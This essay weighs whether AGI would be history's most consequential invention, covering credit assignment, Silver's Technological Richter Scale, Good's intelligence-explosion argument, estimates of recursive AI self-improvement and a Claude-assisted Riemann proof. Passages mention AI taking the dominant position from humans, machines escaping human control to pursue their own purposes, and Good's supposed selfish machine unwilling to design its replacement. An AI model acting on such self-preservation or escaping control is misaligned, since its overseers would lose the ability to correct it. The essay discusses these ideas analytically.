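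In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy objects that such lists show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often. He looked for studies that began with a whole population of ideas instead of the famous cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, that implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where teams confidentially register solved protein structures before publishing, the figure was 2.9%. Formal disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02% of American patents.

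Clancy then asks how long the world would wait for an idea if the researcher working on it gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 or 3% a year, there's a 54 to 67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. An example from the Cold War offers some support for such long waits. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could help with, and then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

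But many more people work on an idea if they can see in advance that it will be important. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy supposes that such an idea might have a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, which leaves a 12% chance that nobody finds it within 20 years. The average wait would be 10 years, compared with 40 years if the yearly chance were 2.5%. He concludes that the main body of human knowledge is fairly secure but its minor ideas are not. Ideas are most at risk when their importance becomes clear only afterwards.

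AGI is far from an overlooked idea, since several companies are working towards it at once. In late November 2026, thezvi's *AI #196* covered new models from OpenAI, a well-received Google model called Gemini Neon, and Anthropic's work on shortening its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Google had also begun to produce mathematical proofs. If one of these companies closed, the others would very probably carry on. Each company might therefore bring AGI forward by only a year or two, as in the example where the invention adds 2 units. Anyone who defends building AGI by saying that somebody else will do it anyway concedes this. They can still argue that it matters who builds it first, because one builder might be more careful than another.

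However, these laboratories are less independent than they look. They read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and rely on the same few chip suppliers, so a war over Taiwan could delay them all. Governments could also agree to stop them. Even a small chance that nobody else would build AGI greatly increases the expected contribution of the first laboratory to do so. Suppose there's a 90% chance that a rival would follow two years later and a 10% chance that nobody ever would. In the thousand-year example, the expected contribution is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 102 units, of which 100 come from the unlikely case.

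### The credit problem

The but-for test credits an invention with whatever would be missing from a world that never had it. This creates another difficulty, because the credit includes the value of later inventions that depend on that invention. AGI as people are now trying to build it needs the transistor, and it needs writing because language models learn from text. The test therefore credits both inventions with the full value of AGI. It also credits writing with everything else that depends on it, including written law and modern science, so writing scores higher than AGI however valuable AGI is.

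Writing therefore comes out ahead however large *V* is, provided that *W* is positive. The same reasoning works for the transistor and for fire. By this test AGI could never be the single greatest invention, and neither could anything else that depends on an earlier one. (There is an exception if AGI turns out badly. *V* would then be negative, the good that writing did would offset part of the harm, and AGI could have the larger total effect.)

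The but-for test also assigns the wrong amount of credit. If two inventions are jointly necessary for a value *V*, each gets credit for all of *V*, for a total of 2*V*. If two laboratories could each have built AGI alone, neither gets any credit, because the other would have built it. Kahane mentions cases in which a fixed amount of importance can be divided among the contributors, but he sets the harder cases aside because his argument doesn't need them.

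The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised a way of dividing credit so that the shares always sum to the total value. Each contributor's share is the value it adds when contributors arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. If two inventions are both needed to produce a value *V*, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds *V*. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets *V*/2. If either of two laboratories would have been enough, the first to arrive adds *V* and the second adds nothing, so each again gets *V*/2.

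This corrects the total but doesn't improve AGI's ranking. Writing would get *W* + *V*/2 and AGI only *V*/2. If a hundred inventions were all necessary, each of them, including AGI, would get a hundredth of AGI's value. The shares also depend on how finely people divide up the past. If writing, the transistor and AGI are the only three contributors, the transistor gets a third of *V*. If the purification of silicon counts as a separate invention, it and the transistor together get half of *V*.

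Altman avoids some of this by ranking the whole sequence that ends in AI. He can count *V* once without dividing it, but his ranking therefore can't show how much of the credit belongs to AI. Other sequences also begin with some of the same steps. For example, writing led to printing, which helped to spread science, which produced vaccines. Anyone who compares that sequence with Altman's faces the credit problem again, because they have to count writing in both or decide how much of it belongs to each.

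A defender of AGI can reply that writing already exists and nobody can now choose to remove it. If inventions are added in the order they actually came, writing contributes *W* and AGI later contributes *V*, so AGI is the greater invention if *V* is larger than *W*. This is a good reply if the goal is to measure how much the next invention will change. But the same rule would later take credit away from AGI. If an AGI designed a cure for cancer, the cure, as the last step, would get the credit for the lives it saved.

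The defender therefore needs a reason to credit AGI with what comes after it without also crediting writing with AGI. The best candidate is that AGI would do the later inventing itself, whereas people did the thousands of years of work between the first clay tablets and the transistor. Similarly, most people give an author more credit for a book than they give the papermaker, although the author needed paper. The strength of this reply depends on how much AGI could invent without people doing most of the work.

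Writing was no easier to replace than AGI would be, because the world doesn't depend on a single inventor for either. People in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica probably invented writing independently, and several laboratories are working on AGI. Comparing the first scribe with AGI in general would repeat the unfair comparison between AGI and the telephone.

### The Technological Richter Scale

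Nate Silver, the statistician and election forecaster, proposed a simpler approach, the Technological Richter Scale, in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. thezvi's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* quotes Silver's definitions in full. The scale runs from 1, a half-formed thought in the shower, to 10. Level 5 is a commercial success that is important in its own category, such as Cool Ranch Doritos. As on the earthquake scale, each level is ten times as powerful as the one below it and about a tenth as common.

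| Level | Silver's description | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | On the short list for technology of the year, with some effects beyond its own field | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, with disruptive effects throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
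| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time, which changed the course of history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | A technology that defines a new epoch and alters the fate of the planet as well as of humanity | AI taking the dominant position from humans, or another "technological singularity" |

The main problem is that the scale has no unit. On the original Richter scale, one step up means that a seismograph records ground waves ten times as large and that the earthquake releases roughly 32 times as much energy. Silver doesn't specify what increases tenfold from a 7 to an 8. It could be income, time saved or lives changed, and the ranking would depend on the choice.

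The descriptions are much clearer about rarity. A 6 is a candidate for technology of the year, a 7 for the decade and an 8 for the century. If the pattern continued, a 9 would be the technology of a millennium and a 10 the technology of ten thousand years, roughly the length of the Holocene, the present geological epoch. But the best invention of a dull century could be less important than the tenth best of a busy one. Rarity shows how an invention compares with others of its time, so each level isn't necessarily ten times as powerful as the last.

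Because the scale has no unit, people can easily dispute where an invention belongs on it. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. thezvi thinks the microwave should rank higher than the blockchain, which he moved down to a low 6 at best after running a poll. He also compares an AI model's estimate that microwaves have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time with the $2 trillion market value of all cryptocurrencies. That comparison doesn't settle much, because it sets a benefit to users against the price of an asset. He thinks credit cards might be an 8, level with the car.

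Silver also changes what he measures partway up his scale. He rates fire a 9 because of what it did. He admits that nuclear weapons are an odd case, but includes them because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, which matters if the scale measures expected value. Expected value is reasonable to measure, but if potential counts, AI might already deserve a 9 for its risks alone, before it has changed the world as much as the printing press did.

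Level 10 matters most for AGI, but it is the least useful level as evidence. Silver defines it partly by AI taking humanity's dominant position, so an AI takeover would be a 10 by definition. He lists no past invention at that level, and Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* names only one earlier 10, the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, which wasn't an invention. Any invention that reached level 10 would therefore be the greatest in history, but the scale doesn't help determine whether AGI would reach it.

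People also disagree about what it would take to reach a 10 on Silver's scale. Second Thoughts requires AI that can do pretty much anything people can do, robots that are nearly as capable, and better materials and manufacturing, but doesn't require that people lose control. thezvi thinks that creating things smarter than humans would rate at least a 10 even if people stayed in charge, and that one could argue for an 11 because it would change the fate of the universe as well as the Earth. By Silver's wording, an AGI that did every office job but left people in charge of the planet might be only a 9. That would put it on the same level as fire and the printing press, and the scale wouldn't show which of them was greatest.

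The scale still helps show what people disagree about. thezvi complains that most of the sensible arguments that advanced AI will turn out fine are really arguments that it will never reach 10. Silver, in *It's time to come to grips with AI*, expects at least a high 7 or low 8 even if AI improves only modestly. That would put AI roughly between social media and the car, and below the wheel.

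## Why would a machine that can invent outrank other inventions?

Earlier inventions helped people invent, but an AGI could do much of the inventing itself. That is the best reason to credit it with whatever comes later. I. J. Good made this argument in 1965 in a few sentences, though it has more steps than it seems to.

### Good's argument

Put in order, the argument that Good gave runs like this.

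1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People would therefore never need to invent anything else, provided the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

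The machine could plausibly improve on its own design at least once. If people were only just able to build it, a better designer should be able to build something better, unless the machine was already close to some limit. But Good compared the machine with "any man", meaning one person at a time. Thousands of people design today's AI systems and the chips they run on. A machine could be a better designer than each of them and still be worse than all of them together, although running many copies of it might close the gap.

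A series of improvements also doesn't have to add up to an explosion. If the first new design is 10% better than the original, the next 5% better than the first, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving for ever but never get more than about 21% better than the original. To rule this out, Good needed a further premise, that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called this the "proportionality thesis". Good didn't argue for it, and most of the later debate is about whether it is true.

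The docility condition matters because of the word "need". Machines that people couldn't control might keep inventing, but for their own purposes, and people would still need things that nobody was inventing for them. Gizmodo has pointed out that people who quote the passage almost always omit both this condition and the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

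That opening claim would rank the machine first for a different reason, since other inventions are of little use if humanity dies out. But the claim doesn't follow from the argument about design, and Good came to doubt it. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which the writer James Barrat later made public, Good said he suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in it.

Good also thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He was right about the circuitry, but AI companies have made a lot of progress without much of that understanding. They train their models on huge amounts of data and run many experiments to find which methods work. This makes the second premise less secure than it looked in 1965, because designing an AI is only partly intellectual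 work. Even a cleverer designer would have to wait for computers to finish running the experiments.

### The version of 1962

Three years earlier, Good had described the same process as an engineering plan in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the cost, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

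Good predicted an "explosive development in science", with progress far faster than ever before and giant strides in medicine every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

In some ways this is the more careful paper. Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. If there was one, people would have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. The machines would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. This describes the chatbots of 2023 fairly well.

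He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

### A method of invention

Economists have a related idea that doesn't depend on superintelligence. In 1957 Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing, because breeders could use the technique to produce new varieties for different regions. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018). They argued that deep learning might be a general-purpose method of invention, useful to researchers in many fields. They also found that machine learning papers shifted sharply towards applications after 2009.

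A method of invention can outrank an ordinary invention because it changes the rate at which new inventions appear. Suppose the world produces 100 useful inventions a year. An ordinary invention is one of the 100. A method that raises the rate by 10% adds ten a year, or 300 over 30 years.

This doesn't yet make AGI special, because earlier inventions also helped people make discoveries. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern give the example of the lens, which was useful in spectacles but also made the microscope and the telescope possible. The printing press and the computer helped researchers in nearly every field. AGI would have to be more consequential than these inventions as well as the wheel.

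A machine that can invent could outrank other inventions for two reasons. A microscope helps people see, and a computer helps them calculate, but people still have to think of the question and work out what the answer means. An AGI could do those parts too. It could also do research on AI, so the method of invention would improve itself.

Even self-improvement isn't new. Blacksmiths made their own hammers, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that engineers use better computer chips to run better tools for designing chips. If AGI is different, it's because its feedback loop would be much stronger.

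### When does the loop accelerate?

A formula from growth theory shows how strong the loop has to be. Let *A* be the level of AI technology and *S* the amount of research effort. Then the rate of improvement is

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *S*^λ × *A*^φ

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) shows how much extra effort helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) shows how past progress affects the next step. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if the easy discoveries have gone.

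Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *k* × *S*^λ × *A*^(φ−1). If a fixed number of people do the research, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, as long as φ is below 1. If AI does the research, so that *S* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ+φ−1). It then rises with *A* if λ + φ is more than 1, or equivalently if λ/(1−φ) is more than 1.

The table works through some cases. In all of them φ is 0.5 and the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months.

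| Who does the research | λ/(1−φ) | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, λ = 0.75 | 1.5 | 10 months | 8.5 months | 2.5 months | 5 years |
| AI, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| AI, λ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 14 months | 17 months | 57 months | 25 years |
| A fixed number of people | – | 17 months | 24 months | 272 months | 75 years |

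In the top row, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the formula gives an infinite *A* after a little over six years. No real machine could become infinitely good, so the formula must fail before then, but it could still hold for several doublings. With λ at 0.25, progress slows even though AI is doing the research and getting better at it.

But even the fading loop completes ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, in 25 years, whereas a fixed number of human researchers would need 75. AI that does its own research could therefore make an enormous difference without an intelligence explosion. Falling just above or just below the threshold also makes only a modest difference to how long those doublings take. They take 8.6 years with λ/(1−φ) at 1.1 and 11.7 years with it at 0.9.

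Yudkowsky compares an intelligence explosion to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction grows if each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, that average was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. A few of the neutrons were released late, which slowed the growth. Without that delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same ratio. The speed of an intelligence explosion would likewise depend on how long each round of improvement takes as well as how much it adds. An AI might rewrite some of its software in an afternoon, but building a new chip factory takes years.

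He also gives arguments for different values of the ratio. For many problems in computer science, each equal gain in performance takes several times more computing power than the last, which suggests that the loop would fade. The error curves that OpenAI's researchers found in 2020 have a similar shape. But human evolution doesn't seem to have needed ever longer periods to produce each advance in intelligence. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. Yudkowsky expects the loop to be strong. But evolution didn't have to run experiments on computer chips, so its record is weak evidence about the resources needed to improve an AI.

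### How strong is the loop now?

The most careful recent estimate comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine researchers that appeared in September. They use *A* for the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that doubling *A* halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. The simple formula assumes that doubling *A* also doubles the research effort. They replace that assumption with two quantities that somebody could measure, and progress accelerates by itself if the product of these three numbers is more than 1:

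- the return to research, which is λ/(1−φ)
- the extra research effort that a more capable AI supplies
- the extra capability that more efficient algorithms bring

One study found that algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments had each also grown about threefold a year. When growth is steady, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of these inputs, which gives a return of about 1.

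They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. They estimate the third number at about 6.5, based on the link between that index and computing power. The loop therefore accelerates if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive for the loop to accelerate.

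The actual gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point, compounded. They would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, although the loop seems to be getting stronger.

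This conclusion depends heavily on the first number. Another estimate they cite, which includes every stage of training, has algorithms improving tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, so the 9% would be enough. An estimate for only the first stage of training, at the largest scale, has algorithms improving 2.5-fold a year, which gives a return of 0.8 and a threshold of about 18%. The 9% could therefore be above or below the threshold, so the evidence doesn't justify Good's "unquestionably" or certainty that he was wrong.

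The formula also treats research effort as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers add up to one strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) disputes this assumption, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. If the assumption is wrong, running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher won't start an intelligence explosion. The copies would have to become able to do tasks they now fail at.

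AI may also improve only some parts of its own design. Suppose that training a model involves two procedures, each of which uses half the computing power. If AI makes one of them need almost no computing power, training needs about half as much as before. Further work on that procedure then achieves almost nothing until somebody improves the other one. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress speeds up and then stalls.

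They also warn that the loop might accelerate only what they call narrow capabilities. An AI gets the most practice at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as writing faster code, and those tasks also help improve AI. It could therefore become superb at improving AI without becoming much better at medicine or running a company. This would be a kind of intelligence explosion, but it would be hard to call it the most consequential event in history.

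Anthropic has tried to measure the loop at its own company. It reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. The company has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

The two findings are compatible. If people's working time were the only limit on research and Claude did its 26% instantly, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half of the work to double the pace. Its help with the work people still do raises the 1.35 figure, but experiments also have to wait for computers, which lowers it.

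Other evidence suggests a stronger loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which people and Claude faced the same research decisions. Models from 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth shows how much the company values the work, but the results may not have grown as much.

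### The Riemann proof

Mathematics is a good place to look for machine invention because mathematicians can tell whether a proof is new and correct. The Riemann Hypothesis is the strongest case so far, if the proof is sound.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is almost certainly correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued on 21 November by the communities that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly the Riemann Hypothesis as Mathlib had already defined it, not an easier statement with the same name. Several independent programs then checked every step, and two of these programs have themselves been mathematically proven never to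 accept a false proof.

According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The lack of a prize so far is therefore not evidence against the proof.

Alpöge and Claude each did part of the work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge built on the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Mint's *Two separate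 maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his note, in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

This counts strongly against the ceiling that Good worried about in 1962. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be inspired even by the standards of gifted people, who had been trying and failing to find one since 1859. An editor's note at the end of Good's essay suggested that even a very good AI might be unable to solve some problems, especially those on which many of the best scientists had made no progress for decades. The editor's example was psychical research, but that field may have lacked progress because the phenomena it studies don't exist.

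The proof is much weaker evidence that AI could take over inventing in general, since few inventions can be tested as quickly and cheaply as a proof. Proofs are among the narrow tasks where Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress. The result also has no immediate practical use, according to International Business Times, although it confirms many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis was true. An invention can be extremely difficult without being very consequential, and this one won't make AI better at research unless the skills behind it carry over to other work.

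It has also left mathematicians to find out why the theorem is true. Alpöge released only the code, because the machine's written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and that his own account of them "might make zero sense".

### Frey's objections

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, thinks people will keep having jobs like that. In a March 2026 Arab News essay, *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, he grants for the sake of argument that future systems will find solutions far beyond the reach of today's models, but he still rejects the last-invention thesis.

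His first objection is that discovery takes many steps, and the weakest one limits the result. The space shuttle *Challenger* had world-class engines and software, but it broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. An AGI might find a promising drug very quickly, but nobody benefits unless someone also tests it on patients, manufactures it in quantity and gets it approved.

This is clearly right about speed. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. Instant discovery would cut the total from twelve years to eight, which is useful but not an explosion. And if each discovery depends on the results of the one before, the eight-year wait recurs at each step.

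Even if an AGI couldn't make trials any faster, it could increase the number of drugs that succeed. About nine in ten of the drugs that enter human trials fail. If an AGI designed better candidates and only seven in ten failed, the same trials would produce three times as many successful drugs. An AGI could also ease some bottlenecks by designing smaller trials or cheaper factories, but it couldn't find out whether patients survive for five years without waiting five years. Bottlenecks like these limit the pace of invention more than the eventual number of inventions.

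Frey next objects that AGI would have to outperform people who use AGI, not just people. If the machine and the person have different blind spots, the two together will do better than either alone. His example is the board game Go. The program AlphaGo's 2016 win over the champion Lee Sedol seemed to settle who played better, but in 2023 researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions.

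The Go story shows that a program can have serious weaknesses that nobody has noticed, which is a good reason to keep people checking. But Frey needs it to show that a program plays better with a person's help, and it doesn't. The researchers found the weakness by training another program to look for it. Chess is a closer comparison, and it counts against Frey. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, strong players working with computers could beat computers alone, but programs are now so good that the human partner adds very little.

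Frey's point is stronger for AGI than for Good's machine. An AGI that only matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work could easily have blind spots that a colleague would catch, whereas Good's machine, which would far surpass everyone at every intellectual activity, would also be better at catching mistakes, including its own. For now the evidence favours Frey, since neither Alpöge nor Claude seems to have been able to prove the Riemann Hypothesis alone. But the advantage of working together may be temporary, as it was in chess, where teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone for some years after 1997.

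He also says that responsibility would have to be automated along with thought. People may well insist that a human sign off on a new drug or aircraft. This wouldn't refute Good, because the person who signs off, though necessary, hasn't invented anything.

Frey's remaining objection concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. Henry Ford's great achievement with the Model T was as much a way of organising production as a car. Delegations came from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union to see his factories because no blueprint contained the know-how, which lay in the routines of workers on the shop floor. Toyota's methods were hard to copy for the same reason. Frey argues that workers may not cooperate with attempts to record everything with cameras and sensors, and that European privacy law would get in the way. The editor of Good's 1962 essay similarly thought that human scientists might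 get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

But an AI can learn some things that nobody can put into words. Most people follow grammar rules they couldn't state, and language models learned those rules from examples. This worked because people leave traces of their grammar in everything they write. A machinist who can tell from the sound that a drill is about to break leaves no such trace, so the objection is strongest for physical work.

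There a machine would have to learn as the machinist did, by doing the job. Robots could in principle do this, and once one robot had learned a skill, its owner could copy it to all the others, which is much easier than sending a delegation to Detroit. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so an AGI that met it might be unable to get this knowledge without people. Frey is therefore probably right about an AGI that works only through a screen, but his argument is weaker for one that can also run a workshop.

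### Last, or most consequential?

Nearly all of Frey's objections are to the word "last". He accepts that AGI would make expertise cheaper and experiments faster, but calls "humanity's last invention" a much stronger claim. It is stronger because machines would have to be able to do every part of inventing without people. If even one kind of invention still needed a human inventor, the claim would be false.

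The claim that AGI would be the most consequential invention can survive many such exceptions. People might keep inventing forever with AGI as a partner, and the partnership might still change more than the printing press did. Alexandr Wang of Meta made this weaker kind of claim in November, when he wrote, according to Common Dreams, that AI could soon become "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field", which leaves room for other contributors.

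The last invention people need to make would not necessarily be the most consequential. An AGI might do everything human inventors do, but only at the same speed and cost, and with no feedback loop to improve it. People would never need to invent anything again, so Good's conclusion would hold. But new inventions would appear at the same rate as before, and the main change would be more free time for some engineers.

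The weaker claim doesn't require an intelligence explosion either. In the fading loop, with λ/(1−φ) at 0.5, AI still improved a thousandfold in a third of the time a fixed number of people would have needed. The claim depends on how many useful inventions AGI adds and how much each is worth.

On that measure, AGI's strongest rival may be experimental science, if a way of working counts as an invention. Science is also a method of invention that works in almost any field, and it had a head start of about 400 years. Suppose it has produced discoveries of equal value at a steady rate over that time. An AGI that doubled the rate would need another 400 years to add as much as science already has, while one that added ten times the present rate would need 40. But the rate has risen a great deal since the seventeenth century, so the past total is smaller relative to science's current yearly output,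 and AGI would catch up sooner.

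## How large were the earlier revolutions?

To be the most consequential invention in history, AGI would have to have larger effects than inventions such as fire, farming, the printing press and the steam engine. Economists and historians have estimated the effects of some of these, but the estimates are patchy, and several are smaller than the inventions' fame would suggest.

### Steam and electricity

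Steam is the best-studied case. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) used growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its causes. He credited steam with the growth that came from giving each worker more engines and railways and from running them more cheaply. By this method, steam added only 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850, peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, and fell to 0.21 between 1870 and 1910.

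So steam did very little for productivity in the decades usually called the industrial revolution. Compounded over all 150 years, these contributions made British workers about 23% more productive.

The delay was mostly due to cost. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam still supplied no more power to the British economy than waterwheels did. Watt's engine worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines burned less than half as much for the same work, but they needed better boilers, and they weren't worth buying for textile mills until the 1840s. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

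Crafts puts the lag after Watt at about 80 years, while the version he published in 2004, *Steam as a general purpose technology*, puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt. Both fit his figures, since the peak period ran from 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent.

Computers raised productivity more than steam did, and sooner. Crafts compares steam with information technology in the United States, which added 0.68 points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1974 and 1990 and 1.79 points a year between 1996 and 2001. Compounded from 1974 to 2001, its contribution raised output per worker by about 30%. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which nobody has done for steam engines, and Crafts roughly estimates that this adds nearly 0.2 points a year to the computer figures. Without the adjustment, 28 years of computing still raised American productivity about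 as much as 150 years of steam raised Britain's.

Few historians would conclude that the computer has already mattered as much as steam. The method leaves out spillovers, such as the savings factories made by clustering in cities and the trade that steamships made possible. Crafts warns that it also doesn't show how much slower Britain would have grown without steam. Without steam engines, mill owners would have spent some of the money on more waterwheels. The 23% could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of counterfactual impact.

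Electricity also took decades to speed up growth substantially, though not as many. The economic historian Paul David found that it gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s. At first, factory owners simply replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. David linked the spread of these motors to about half of the speed-up in American manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

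### Printing and fertiliser

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 printers were working in at least 205 European cities. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared cities that had a press by then with otherwise similar cities that did not. The printing cities had grown no faster before 1500, but over the next century they grew 60% faster and ended up about a fifth larger than they would otherwise have been.

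Printers might have picked cities that were about to prosper. To check, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. Only a few men in Mainz knew how to make the type, and they spread outwards from there, so nearer cities tended to get presses first for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The estimated effect was still large. Most of the gain went to ports, where merchants had a use for what the presses produced. Hundreds of printed manuals taught them to calculate interest and exchange rates and to keep double-entry accounts.

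This is good evidence that printing helped the cities that had it, but weaker evidence about Europe as a whole. More people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants, and one place's gain could be another's loss. Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for 18% of European city growth in the sixteenth century, assuming that presses did not slow growth elsewhere. Economists have found no sign of printing's effects in measures of overall productivity or income per person.

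Synthetic fertiliser may have the most impressive statistic of any invention. The environmental scientist Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that food grown with synthetic nitrogen was feeding about 48% of the world's population, or more than three billion people. Plants need nitrogen in a form they can absorb, and in 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make one such compound, ammonia, from nitrogen in the air. The first factory opened in 1913, but most farmers used little synthetic fertiliser until after the Second World War.

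Without Haber, three billion people would not necessarily have starved. Farmers would have planted more beans and clover, which add nitrogen to the soil, and people would have eaten less meat. Chemists already had two other, more expensive ways of fixing nitrogen from the air. Much of the difference in population would have come from fewer births.

### Seven inventions compared

The other three have worse numbers or none. The usual measure for farming is population. A 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer used estimates of about 4 million people worldwide in 10,000 BCE, only 5 million in 5000 BCE, and 170 million in the year 1. Nobody has a credible figure for the effect of fire, which made cooking possible and probably changed how human bodies evolved. Researchers can estimate how many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not how many wars nuclear weapons have since prevented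 or how likely they are to cause a far worse one.

| Invention | Best estimate of its effect | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | No credible figure | Unknown; the oldest traces are about a million years old, and regular use became common much later |
| Farming | World population rose about fortyfold from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 (Kremer's series) | About 5,000 years before the population grew much |
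| Printing | Cities with early presses grew 60% faster from 1500 to 1600 (Dittmar) | 50 to 150 years |
| Steam | British output per worker rose about 23% over 150 years (calculated from Crafts) | 80 to 100 years |
| Electricity | About half of the speed-up in US manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s (David) | About 40 years |
| Synthetic fertiliser | Food for about 48% of the world's people in 2008 (Erisman and colleagues) | About 40 years to mass use |
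| Nuclear weapons | Roughly 110,000 to 210,000 deaths in 1945; no good estimate of the effect since | Three weeks after the first test |

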